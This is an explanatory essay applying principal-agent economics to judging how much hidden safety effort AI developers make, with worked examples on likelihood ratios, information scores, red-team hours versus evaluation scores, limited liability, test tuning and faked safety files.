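# Which safety evidence should decide an AI developer's liability, licence or payment

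## The problem of judging safety effort that no outsider can see

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a safety report when they release a new model. The report gives test results, describes the model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and lists the safeguards. Regulators, courts, insurers and business customers rely heavily on these reports because very few of them can observe the safety work itself.

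Suppose two developers publish safety reports with the same scores and safeguards. At the first company, forty people spent a year trying to make the model misbehave and fixing the faults they found. At the second, four people ran the standard tests for a week and saw nothing alarming. A regulator must decide whether each company may sell its model to hospitals. The first company has probably fixed faults that the standard tests miss, so the regulator would like to treat the two differently, but it can't tell from the reports which company did more safety work.

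The case is invented, though one insider has described something similar. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he wrote that AI firms are not "nearly careful enough", and that he blamed the pace at OpenAI, where launches follow each other too quickly for people to take proper care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices, and even someone who has read all 12 reports has no good way to tell who is right.

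### What hidden effort consists of

Hidden effort is the money, staff, computing power, time and care that a developer puts into safety but outsiders cannot observe directly. Each is hard to observe for a slightly different reason.

The best-documented case concerns computing power. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, whose job was to prevent future AI from disempowering or destroying humanity. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team got about 1% to 2%, a tenth or less of what was pledged, and on the oldest hardware. Fortune (2024) had already reported, citing unnamed sources, that managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity. The pledge was public from the start, but the shortfall came out through leaks after OpenAI had dissolved the team.

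Outsiders can count a developer's safety teams, but they may not be able to tell from an organisation chart whether a change has weakened safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists three OpenAI safety teams that closed between May 2024 and February 2026, followed by a reorganisation that put the remaining safety staff under a research executive. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, defended the reorganisation as giving safety staff an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models. Critics replied that a team inside research has less power to delay a launch.

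In the same memo, quoted in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, Chen wrote that the company's "release cycles have come down greatly". Shorter cycles don't necessarily mean an equal loss of testing, since faster tools could make up for some of the lost time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file a short digital fingerprint of each model version with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later, before using that version for anything except safety tests. The filing would prove that the days had passed, but other evidence would be needed to show whether anyone worked hard during them.

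A developer's accounts record its spending, but the developer chooses what to label as safety. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it easier to sell, so an accountant could book the cost under either safety or product development.

Care is the hardest part of safety effort for outsiders to see, because a company can pay for a safeguard, describe it accurately and leave it switched off. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reported a similar warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" at the laboratories.

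### Luck, skill and wealth

The standard reason for caution about judging developers by results alone is that results also depend on things outside their control. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) writes the result of someone's work as x = e + ε, where e is effort and ε is everything outside that person's control, including measurement error. The observer sees only x, which would reveal effort exactly if ε were always zero.

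Chance plays a large part in whether an AI developer has an accident. Suppose careful work cuts the risk of a serious accident from 5% a year to 1% (these figures are made up). A careless developer then has a 95% chance of avoiding one in a given year, and a careful developer has a 99% chance, so a year without an accident is very weak evidence of care. An accident is stronger evidence of carelessness, but careful developers occasionally have them too.

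Some results are hard to interpret even in hindsight. The News International reports that OpenAI cancelled its latest model in autumn 2026 after testing found safety problems. The tests evidently worked, which suggests the company put effort into safety, but it had still built a model it could not release, which could count against it.

Differences in skill also make effort hard to judge from results. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* uses the example of a surgeon, whom nobody can watch at every moment and whose results are a poor basis for pay. A gifted surgeon on a lazy day may do better than a diligent but mediocre one. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) models performance as rising with both a worker's ability (type, θ) and effort (action, a), neither of which the client sees. Economists call the problem of hidden ability adverse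 selection and the problem of hidden effort moral hazard. Wealth has much the same effect as ability. A rich developer can buy a respectable safety report with a tiny share of its budget, while a small one might struggle for months to produce the same document.

A regulator deciding on a licence should consider more than effort, because a hard-working company can still produce a dangerous model. But penalties and rewards work by changing what a developer chooses to do, and a developer can choose how much effort to make, while it has no control over its luck and acquires skill slowly.

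### Principals, signals and moral hazard

In this branch of economics, the principal wants the effort made and sets the consequences, while the agent does the work. For AI safety, the principal is a regulator, a court, an insurer or a buyer, and the agent is the developer. The textbook principal is an employer who pays wages. A regulator fits the role less neatly, since it mostly forbids and fines, and the harm it worries about falls on the public. The model still covers regulators, and *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021) applies it to the regulation of social media platforms.

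A signal is anything the principal can observe whose likely value depends on effort. It can be worth using even if it is imperfect. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979), the paper behind much of this theory, uses the example of driving. A person who drives more carefully will presumably have fewer accidents, small and large, though no single trip proves how careful they are.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take too little care when care requires money or effort, others don't observe it, and they bear part of the harm. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $2 million and prevents, on average, $10 million of harm. Society should want the measure, but if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, the measure saves it only $1 million. A developer that considers only its own finances will skip it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes the same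 problem in a team that shares its output, where each member weighs all of its own effort against a fraction of the gain and so does too little.

The problem arises only when all three conditions hold. If the regulator could see effort, it could demand the right amount and punish anything less. If the developer had to pay for all the harm and could afford to, it would buy the $2 million measure without being told to. If precautions cost nothing, the developer would need no incentive to take them.

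Despite moral hazard, developers can still have reason to invest in safety without outside intervention. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on another company's AI model bear costs when it proves unsafe. They will therefore pay more for access to a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to collect the higher fee. Competition among those companies generally raises the investment further. This incentive depends on customers bearing the cost of failures, so the fee does not reflect harm to strangers whom neither the developer nor its customers will have to compensate.

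### Five kinds of evidence

What principals have to go on falls roughly into five groups.

- Evaluation scores are a model's results on fixed sets of questions or tasks, such as whether it will help someone make a toxin. The developer runs most of these tests, and outside testing firms and government institutes run others.
- Red-team findings are the failures that testers uncover by attacking a model on purpose, as a hostile user would. The testers may be the developer's own staff, specialists it hires, or independent researchers.
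- Interpretability audits look at the computations inside a model, as well as its answers, for signs of dangerous knowledge or concealed aims. Mostly the developer's researchers carry them out, because an outsider needs the developer's permission to see inside a private model.
- Incident reports describe harm that a model has caused, or near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. They come from developers, and also from users, victims, security researchers and journalists.
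- Safety documents and internal records range from published policies to private logs, budgets and test results. The developer writes them, and their worth depends a good deal on whether an independent party has checked them.

The developer is involved in all five, and can often decide how much an outsider sees. More documents do not necessarily help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that having a million documents helps an auditor no more than having none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

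### Three kinds of consequence

Liability comes after harm, when a court decides whether the developer must pay for it. The European Union is widening liability, and its member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a new product liability law. Covington (2025) explains that the law covers AI and other software and holds manufacturers liable for defective products even if the victim does not prove carelessness. Evidence about the product still matters, and Reed Smith notes that courts will presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

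A regulator decides whether a developer may operate before harm occurs, at least in principle. It can use powers from the legislature to grant a licence, attach conditions to it or take it away. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects many governments to want confidence that a model has gone through appropriate safety testing before they allow its release.

Payment and insurance terms are up to buyers and insurers. A hospital can make a contract depend on an audit, and an insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. In the model of *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023), an insured company chooses high effort when that effort greatly reduces errors and does not cost too much, and the insurer can encourage high effort by writing quality requirements into the policy. Insurers also need a reason to make an effort, and *When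 Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) links their effort to the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and to the structure of the market.

Some lawmakers have suggested a liability shield, a legal limit on what victims can claim, for developers that submit to audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that giving developers a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. A company that did a week of safety work could pass such an audit and get the same protection as one that did a year of it.

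### Which evidence would look different if the developer had worked less?

Any piece of evidence should pass this test before a consequence is attached to it. For the two developers, the published scores and the list of safeguards fail. The staff rosters would pass, because forty people working for a year is about 500 times as much labour as four people working for a week. A dated log of faults found and repaired would also pass, provided somebody had checked that the company made the entries at the time. Holmström's informativeness principle is a precise version of this rough test, under which a signal improves a contract exactly when it adds information about effort to what is already observed.

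A regulator that picks its evidence only after an accident loses much of the effect that evidence can have on effort. In Holmström's model, evidence affects effort because the agent knows beforehand what will count. The principal can predict from the contract how hard the agent will work, and so learns nothing new about effort when the evidence arrives.

Governments and companies are making these choices now. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new legal duty, although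 Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that its text leaves room to turn the steps into law later. Krywko reported less than two weeks before the signing that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Existing rules, including the state AI laws, give auditors little to measure against. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that these rules generally require a company to have some safety policy, which in some places need not even be detailed.

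## Measuring how much a signal says about effort

Many pieces of evidence would look only slightly different if the developer had worked less on safety. A model that a company spent a year testing and fixing probably does a little better on a public safety benchmark than one it tested for a week. Whether that difference justifies a fine or a licence condition depends on how large it is compared with the effects of everything else that changes the score.

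### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability under high effort divided by its probability under low effort. In the earlier example, the yearly risk of a serious accident was 1% with care and 5% without. An accident therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/5, or 0.2, and a year without one has a ratio of 99/95, or about 1.04. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so an observer learns nothing about effort from it.

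The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Ten years in a row without an accident have a combined ratio of about 1.5, which is still weak evidence of care. It would take about 39 such years to offset a single accident.

### When a second signal adds nothing

Suppose a regulator already observes an outcome x and could also use a signal y. Write a for the developer's effort, and f(x, y; a) for the probability of seeing x and y together when effort is a. In 1979 Holmstrom proved that y is worthless exactly when this probability splits into two factors:

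f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Effort appears only in h, and h does not depend on y. So if the developer works harder, the probabilities of all pairs with the same x change by the same proportion. Once the regulator knows x, any further evidence about y has a likelihood ratio of 1. Statisticians call such an x a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the pair's information about effort.

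Jiang, in *Models of agency problems*, gives the example of a signal that equals the outcome plus random noise. Suppose a regulator has a developer's exact test result, and a newspaper prints the same result with occasional typing errors. The printed number tends to be higher when the developer has worked harder, so it passes the rough test of looking different when the developer works less. But it adds no information about effort for a regulator who already has the exact result, and basing the developer's pay on both numbers would make that pay vary with the newspaper's typing errors.

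If the probability does not split in this way, y is valuable, meaning some contract that uses it makes both the principal and the agent strictly better off. This holds however noisy y is, provided it costs nothing to collect and use. Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, independently proved that imperfect information about effort has positive value. Holmstrom's theorem also covers the opposite case, in which a signal has no value.

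One might expect a very noisy signal to add more risk than it is worth. The solution is to let very little depend on it. If a regulator cuts the stake on a signal to a tenth, the incentive falls to a tenth, but the cost of the extra risk falls to about a hundredth. At a small enough stake the incentive is worth more than the risk. (The theorem has exceptions when its assumptions fail, and some of them matter for AI developers.)

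The same test works when the regulator already has several signals and is considering one more. A signal's value therefore depends on what else the regulator can see. For example, the same document could help an insurer that has no other evidence but add nothing for an auditor with access to the company's logs.

### The likelihood score, and why pay should follow it

A likelihood ratio compares two levels of effort, but a developer can usually choose any level in between. Holmstrom therefore uses f_a/f, where f is the probability of a result and f_a is the rate at which that probability changes as effort rises. Statisticians call this ratio the score, but "likelihood score" avoids confusion when the evidence includes test scores. A result with a likelihood score of 0.1 becomes roughly 10% more probable with one more unit of effort, and a result with a negative likelihood score becomes less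 probable. Weighted by probability, the likelihood scores of all possible results average zero, because probabilities must add up to 1 and any increase in some must be offset by decreases in others.

The formula for the likelihood score depends on how the noise is distributed. Azevedo and Wolff (2025) list it for a dozen distributions in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*. If a result y follows a normal distribution with mean a and variance σ², the score is (y − a)/σ², so the further a result falls below expectations, the more strongly it points to low effort. Student's t distribution looks similar but produces extreme results more often. Its score returns towards zero for very bad results because they are more likely to be freak events, so a severe failure can be weaker evidence of low effort than a moderate one.

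If the principal does not mind risk, Holmstrom's rule for the best contract is

1/u′(w) = λ + μ · f_a/f

Here w is the agent's pay and u′(w) is the extra satisfaction, or utility, from one more unit of pay. The number λ sets the general level of pay, and μ sets how strongly pay responds to the evidence. An agent who dislikes risk values an extra dollar less the more it already has, so 1/u′(w) rises with pay. The agent therefore earns more for results with higher likelihood scores.

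Holmstrom explains the rule by weighing stronger incentives against added risk. Suppose the principal slightly raises pay for one result. The effect on the agent's incentive is proportional to f_a, how much effort changes the chance of that result. The harm from added risk is proportional to f, the chance of the result. The principal should therefore concentrate bonuses and penalties where f_a is large relative to f, because they strengthen incentives most per unit of risk there.

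### The repairman

Holmstrom's example is a repairman who maintains a machine. His effort a is the average time the machine runs before it breaks down, and the actual running time x follows an exponential distribution with mean a. The owner earns 1 for each unit of running time. The repairman's utility is 2√w − a², where w is his pay, so extra pay matters less to him as he earns more, and extra effort becomes more unpleasant as he works harder.

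In Holmstrom's example, if the owner could see the repairman's effort, the best contract would pay a flat wage of 1/4 for an effort of 1. When the owner sees only the machine's running time, x, effort falls to 1/2 and pay becomes (1/4 + x/2)². The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, 1/4 if it runs for the expected half unit, and about 1.56 if it runs for two units. His pay averages 5/16. A flat wage of 1/4 would give him the same utility from pay, so the owner pays an extra 1/16 to compensate him for the risk.

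The machine could also have a second part that can stop it, over which the repairman has no control. If the owner can't tell which part failed, pay can depend only on running time. If the owner can tell, Holmstrom's rule gives the repairman more when the second part was at fault.

Suppose the outside part lasts half a unit of time on average, the same as the repairman's part when his effort is 1/2, and the owner wants to keep his effort at that level. If the machine stops after a quarter of a unit, the best contract pays the repairman 1/4 when nobody knows which part failed. When the cause is known, it pays him 1/16 if his own part failed and 9/16 if the outside part did. Knowing the cause cuts his average pay by a quarter, from 1/2 to 3/8, while his effort and average utility stay the same. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a record showing whether a harmful failure began in its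 model or in software that a customer had built around it.

### Putting a number on a signal

Holmstrom warned that his theorem "says nothing about how valuable y is". He suggested that, roughly, a signal y is more valuable the more it makes f_a/f vary, but thought this would be difficult to formalise. Edmans (2014) points out in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* that a principal deciding whether to pay for more precise evidence must quantify its benefit, which is hard in the general model.

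The derivation is easy, and takes five steps, if the repairman's utility from pay w is 2√w and the cost of effort is any function V(a) that rises ever more steeply. Here s is the likelihood score, I is its variance, and V′(a) is the cost of one more unit of effort.

1. With this utility, 1/u′(w) equals √w, so Holmstrom's rule becomes √w = λ + μs.
2. The agent's utility from pay is 2√w = 2λ + 2μs. Because s averages zero, this averages 2λ.
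3. One more unit of effort changes the probability of each result in proportion to s. It therefore raises average utility from pay by the average of (2λ + 2μs) · s, which is 2μI.
4. The agent chooses the effort at which this gain equals the extra cost, so 2μI = V′(a), and μ = V′(a)/(2I).
5. Average pay is the average of (λ + μs)², which is λ² + μ²I. Substituting for μ gives

average pay = λ² + V′(a)²/(4I)

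The first term, λ², is the flat payment that would give the agent the same utility, and the principal would need to pay only this if it could see effort. The second term is the extra pay that compensates the agent for risk. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, likewise divides the total into a first-best cost and an agency cost, and notes that better information reduces only the agency cost.

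The variance I is the information score, or Fisher information. For a signal with normal noise, it is the squared shift in the signal caused by one more unit of effort, divided by the signal's variance. Doubling the score halves the extra pay. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise cuts the score to a quarter, so the extra pay quadruples.

The formula reproduces the repairman's numbers. At an effort of 1/2, one more unit of effort costs him 1 and the running time has an information score of 4, so the extra pay is 1/16. Adding the uncontrollable part lowers the score to 1 if nobody knows which part failed, which gives extra pay of 1/4, and to 2 if the owner knows, which gives 1/8.

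The formula depends on two technical conditions. First, λ + μs must not fall below zero, because a square root can't be negative. Normal noise has no lower limit, so the contract needs a minimum payment, and the formula is a good approximation only if the developer rarely hits that minimum. Second, the agent must not prefer to give up entirely, because the fourth step considers only small changes in effort, a shortcut economists call the first-order approach. Azevedo and Wolff found that the shortcut fails mainly when the agent has poor alternatives, because the principal can then offer a tough contract that pays nothing until output is fairly close to the target. In their main example, it fails when the agent would accept the equivalent of losing $1,000, but works at every positive reservation wage they show.

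### Other attitudes to risk

There is no particular reason to think an AI developer has a square-root utility, though assuming one is convenient. Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, found a ranking of signals that holds under quite general assumptions about the agent's utility. One set of signals is at least as good as another if its likelihood scores are a mean-preserving spread of the other set's, which means they have the same distribution as the other set's scores with added noise that averages zero.

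Adding noise of this kind always raises the variance, so any set of signals that ranks higher on Kim's test also has a higher information score. The reverse is not always true, but it is when the noise is normal, because the likelihood score is then normally distributed around zero, and a normal distribution with a larger variance is a mean-preserving spread of a narrower one with the same mean. The information score's ranking of two signals with normal noise therefore doesn't depend on the square-root assumption.

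Accident records are harder to compare with test results. With only two levels of effort, the likelihood score is 1 minus the ratio of the result's probability under low effort to its probability under high effort. In the accident example, the score is −4 for an accident and about 0.04 for a year without one, with a variance of 0.16. Under square-root utility, a test with normal noise and an information score of 0.2 would be the better signal. But the accident record occasionally produces a very low score and the test almost never does, so the test's scores are not a mean-preserving spread of the accident record's. Which is better may depend on how the developer feels about a small chance of a very large penalty.

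*Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* notes that Kim's test can seldom rank the information that two auditing policies produce. It proposes a broader test that often can, given a further assumption about the agent's utility.

A very rich developer may not mind risk, but the quality of the signal still matters because there is a limit to what any company can pay. Without that limit, the principal could use even a poor signal, multiplying the rewards and penalties until the developer made the right effort, and would owe it nothing for the added risk. Demougin and Fluet (1998), in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*, study an agent who is indifferent to risk but whose penalties are capped. They find that the cheapest contract pays a bonus for only the most favourable result and treats all other results alike. In their example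 of a test with several independent checks, an agent who fails one check loses the same bonus as an agent who fails them all.

The number of failed checks still contains information about effort, but the principal doesn't need it. Demougin and Fluet, following Kim, note that a statistician wants to estimate something hidden while a principal wants to influence it, and the two may need different information.

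The information score is still useful for a developer that doesn't mind risk. If pay rises linearly with a normally distributed signal, the standard deviation of pay has to be V′(a)/√I to produce the required effort. Pay therefore has to vary widely when the information score is low, and the largest penalties may be more than the developer can afford.

A single information score also measures effort as one quantity, although safety effort has several parts. Staff rosters could have a high score for labour and a score near zero for care. Xia asks when one performance measure is cheaper than another, whatever the agent's costs and whichever action the principal wants. Answering this requires comparing everything that contracts based on each measure could motivate the agent to do, which a single number can't capture. For most practical purposes, a separate score for each kind of effort that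 matters is probably enough.

### Comparing an evaluation score with red-team hours

Suppose a regulator can use a developer's score on a safety evaluation, the number of hours its staff spent attacking the model (red-team hours), or both. In this invented example, one more unit of effort raises the score by 2 points and red-team hours by 3, on average. The score has a standard deviation of 8 points, and the hours have a standard deviation of 4. Assume that the noise is normally distributed and that an auditor has confirmed the hours. A real regulator could estimate how much effort shifts the evaluation score by paying testers to do different amounts of safety work on copies of the same model.

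The information score of the evaluation is 2²/8² = 0.0625. For red-team hours it is 3²/4² = 0.5625, nine times as high.

If the noise in the two signals is independent, their information scores add up. The probability of seeing both results is then the product of their separate probabilities, and the likelihood score is the rate of change of that probability's logarithm. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the pair's likelihood score is the sum of the two separate ones. Because those two are independent, the variance of their sum, which is the pair's information score, is the sum of their variances. Together, the evaluation and the hours have an information score of 0.625.

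The table shows the extra pay for risk when the flat payment would be 100 and one more unit of effort lowers the developer's utility by 1 unit. The last two rows assume the regulator also knows how capable the model is in general.

| What the regulator observes | Information score | Extra pay for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score | 0.0625 | 4.00 |
| Red-team hours | 0.5625 | 0.44 |
| Evaluation score and red-team hours | 0.625 | 0.40 |
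| Evaluation score and capability | 1 | 0.25 |
| Evaluation score, capability and red-team hours | 1.5625 | 0.16 |

A regulator that starts with the evaluation score saves 3.60 by adding red-team hours, while one that starts with the hours saves only about 0.04 by adding the score. Holmstrom's theorem implies that both additions are worthwhile if they are free. But adding the score would not be worthwhile if the evaluation cost more than about 0.04 to run and check.

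The regulator must also decide how much weight to give each signal within a contract. In *Sensitivity, Precision, and Linear Aggregation of Signals for Performance Evaluation*, Banker and Datar (1989) worked out when the best contract depends on a weighted sum of the signals, and what the weights should be. Each weight is proportional to the signal's sensitivity (how far it shifts with effort) times its precision (1 divided by its variance). This product is 2/64, or about 0.03 per point, for the evaluation score and 3/16, or about 0.19 per hour, for red-team hours.

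Banker and Datar warned that these weights do not measure how valuable a signal is. One reason is that the weights depend on the signal's units. Suppose the evaluator divides every score by 10, so that effort shifts it by 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The weight rises tenfold to about 0.31 per point, more than the weight on an hour of red-teaming, but the information score is still 0.0625. A contract can therefore put a large weight on a signal that provides little information about effort.

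### When the regulator knows the model's capability

A more capable model often scores higher on a safety evaluation even if its developer has done no extra safety work. Suppose the score has a variance of 64, of which 60 comes from differences in general capability and 4 from other noise, and that safety effort has no effect on capability.

Capability alone then provides no evidence of safety effort, because its likelihood ratio is always 1 and its information score is zero. But if the regulator knows how many points capability added to the evaluation score, it can subtract them. One more unit of effort still shifts the remainder by 2 points, while the variance falls from 64 to 4. The evaluation's information score therefore increases from 0.0625 to 1 and rises above the score for red-team hours.

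This agrees with Holmstrom's condition. The joint probability of an evaluation score and a capability level can't be split into two factors, one that leaves out effort and one that leaves out capability, because the same score is evidence of more effort from a weak model than from a strong one. A fact that is uninformative about effort by itself can therefore make another signal much more informative, and a regulator that excludes every such fact may lose some of its best evidence. In the best contract, each point of capability has a weight of −0.5 and each point of evaluation score has a weight of +0.5, which is another reason not to read the weights as measures of how much each thing is valued.

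Running more evaluations would not solve the problem. Suppose ten evaluations of the same model each have their own noise variance of 4 and all share the capability variance of 60. Their average has a variance of 60.4, which raises the information score only from 0.0625 to about 0.066. Averaging reduces the separate noise but not the variance from capability, which shifts all ten results together. If the regulator knew the model's capability, the ten evaluations together would have an information score of 10.

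The evaluation's information score would exceed that of red-team hours only if the measure of capability removed about 95% of the capability variance. Removing half would raise the score only to about 0.12, compared with 0.5625 for red-team hours.

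## Checking whether an informative signal should carry a penalty or reward

Red-team hours had a high information score in the earlier example, but a regulator shouldn't set fines or payments based on that score alone. The score doesn't measure whether the developer can pay a larger penalty or how it will behave once money depends on the signal.

### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a developer has $100 million in assets and its model causes $500 million in harm. A court can order it to pay the full amount but can collect only $100 million. Such a developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for all the harm it may cause, so raising the penalty above its assets doesn't deter it further. With the accident risks used earlier, 1% a year with care and 5% without, care prevents an average of $20 million in harm each year but saves the developer an average of only $4 million.

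Suppose investigators recover the developer's safety logs after the accident. If the logs contain signs of carelessness, the court might double the damages to 1,000, but the developer would still lose 100.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, proved that an informative signal can be worthless when the agent's liability is limited. In their example, an agent gets a good result with probability 2/3 after working hard and 1/4 after shirking. The principal also sees a second signal, which has two possible readings. A bad result with one reading is 1/3 as likely after hard work as after shirking, and a bad result with the other is 2/3 as likely, so the signal is informative about effort. But the agent is indifferent to risk and its pay can't fall below zero, so the cheapest contract pays 2.4 times the cost of effort after a good result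 and nothing after a bad one, regardless of the second signal.

A court could instead use good logs to reduce the penalty. This strengthens the incentive to take care only if an accident with good logs is more likely under care than under carelessness. Since accidents are five times as likely without care, good logs would have to be more than five times as likely with care as without it. Suppose 90% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones have good logs. If the court excused developers with good logs, taking care would save a developer 4.4 a year instead of 4. If the figures were 60% and 40%, the saving would fall to 2.6, because the court would excuse too many careless developers.

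The weaker logs could still be useful in years without an accident, when the developer has money to lose. A fine of 10 for bad logs in those years would add 1.74 to the saving from care. It would also cost a careful developer nearly 4 a year on average, since 40% of careful developers have bad logs. (Insurance or capital requirements could help by making more than 100 available after an accident.)

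Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that when rewards are also capped, extra signals are valuable only for middling results. For an AI developer with assets of 100, this suggests that evidence of fault does more for incentives after a harm of 50 than after a harm of 500, because the court can double a penalty of 50 or cancel it. Investigators would still want to know what caused the larger accident, to prevent another.

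Evidence can also arrive too late to affect a penalty. Investors noticed Enron's misleading accounting only when the company was already going bankrupt, as Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2026) point out in *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?*

### Tuning to the test

Suppose a model's score on a safety evaluation is 3t + g, where t is effort spent tuning the model to the test and g is effort spent making it safer in use. True safety is g. Without a bonus, the developer's staff would put in 10 units of effort and don't mind how they split it between t and g. If the regulator pays a flat amount, it can ask them to put all 10 units into g, so the score and true safety are both 10.

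If the regulator pays for each point instead, a unit of tuning earns three times as much as a unit of safety work. The developer then does only tuning, perhaps 12 units of it now that the work is paid. The score rises to 36 and safety falls to zero.

The regulator could not detect this problem from the information score. A unit of tuning shifts the evaluation result by 3 points and a unit of genuine work by 1, so with the same noise the information score is nine times as high for tuning.

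*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard analysis of this problem. In one example, a builder remodels a house, and the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best linear contract is a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

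Usually, extra work on one task makes another harder without replacing it entirely. For an agent who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the reward per unit of the measured task becomes

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of the measured task, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much a unit of the measured task adds to the agent's cost of doing the next unit of the unmeasured task, and C₂₂ is how much a unit of the unmeasured task adds to that same cost. Suppose B₁ is 2, B₂ is 5 and C₂₂ is 1.

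- If C₁₂ is 0.2, the best reward is 1, half of what the measured task is worth.
- If C₁₂ is 0.6, the best reward is −1, so the principal should discourage a useful task because it takes too much away from a more important one.
- If C₁₂ is −0.2, the tasks help each other, as when finding a model's faults makes them easier to fix. The best reward is then 3, more than the measured task is worth by itself.

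The case for flat pay depends on the agent doing some useful work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. An AI developer might do genuine safety work because its staff care about it or its customers will pay for it. The case is weakest for the developers that worry regulators most, those that would do no safety work without a bonus, because the regulator would get nothing from them in return for a flat payment.

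Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A developer could pay one team for benchmark results and pay a separate team fixed salaries to look for dangers that no benchmark covers. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that a company may do best to appoint a manager biased towards the activity it measures less accurately.

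### Evidence worth faking

Besides tuning a model to a test, a developer can change the evidence without changing the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

Suppose 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones can honestly produce a clean safety file, so a clean file has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the developer being careful. The regulator then offers a payment for a clean file. A developer who can't produce one honestly can fake it, at a cost equally likely to be anything from zero to $10 million, and does so if the cost is less than the payment.

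| Payment for a clean file | Careful developers with one | Careless developers with one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| $1 million | 82% | 28% | 2.9 |
| $5 million | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| $10 million | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

A regulator that studied files from before the payment would estimate the ratio at 4. If it then offered $10 million, it could learn nothing about effort from a clean file. The payment would still give developers some reason to be careful, because a careful developer is less likely to need a fake, but the money spent on faking would not improve safety.

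The regulator therefore needs to estimate the likelihood ratio when a penalty or reward depends on the signal. It could start with a small payment, thoroughly investigate a random sample of files, and check whether the ratio falls as the payment grows.

Another response is to discount the evidence. *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates* (Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, 2021) models managers who can manipulate the records that accountants use to measure performance. In the model, the best accounting rule sets the estimate below what the records indicate so that it is right on average. A regulator could discount safety claims in the same way if it knew roughly how much developers exaggerate, but a discount can't separate honest files from fake ones that look the same.

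### Large shortcuts

The information score depends on what happens when effort changes slightly. A developer may be more tempted to abandon a safety programme than to trim it. Suppose it has three choices:

| Choice | Net cost | Yearly accident risk | Safety staff hours logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme | $10 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| Trimmed programme | $9 million | 1.5% | 9,000 |
| Sham programme | $0 | 5% | 10,000 |

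In the sham programme, the safety staff come to work but spend their time on the next product, so their work earns back its cost. Logged hours reveal trimming but don't help detect the sham.

We assume for now that the developer can pay any penalty. Trimming saves $1 million and raises the risk of an accident by half a percentage point, so an accident penalty of $200 million is just enough to deter it. Deterring the sham takes a penalty of $250 million, which also deters trimming, so the regulator gains nothing by tying a further penalty or reward to the logged hours. A spot check on what the staff were doing would be more useful. If it caught the sham half the time and led to a $4 million fine when it did, the accident penalty could fall to $200 million and still deter both.

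Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, make the same point about an employee who could shirk or could put the company's money into a pet project. Office hours help to reveal shirking, but it takes a targeted audit to reveal the pet project. They call a signal globally informative if it helps to distinguish the desired effort e* from every alternative e. Formally, for each e there must be some outcome q at which the ratio

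p(q, s; e) / p(q, s; e*)

changes with the signal s, where p is the probability of seeing q and s together. They prove that a globally informative signal is almost always valuable if flat pay would not produce the desired effort.

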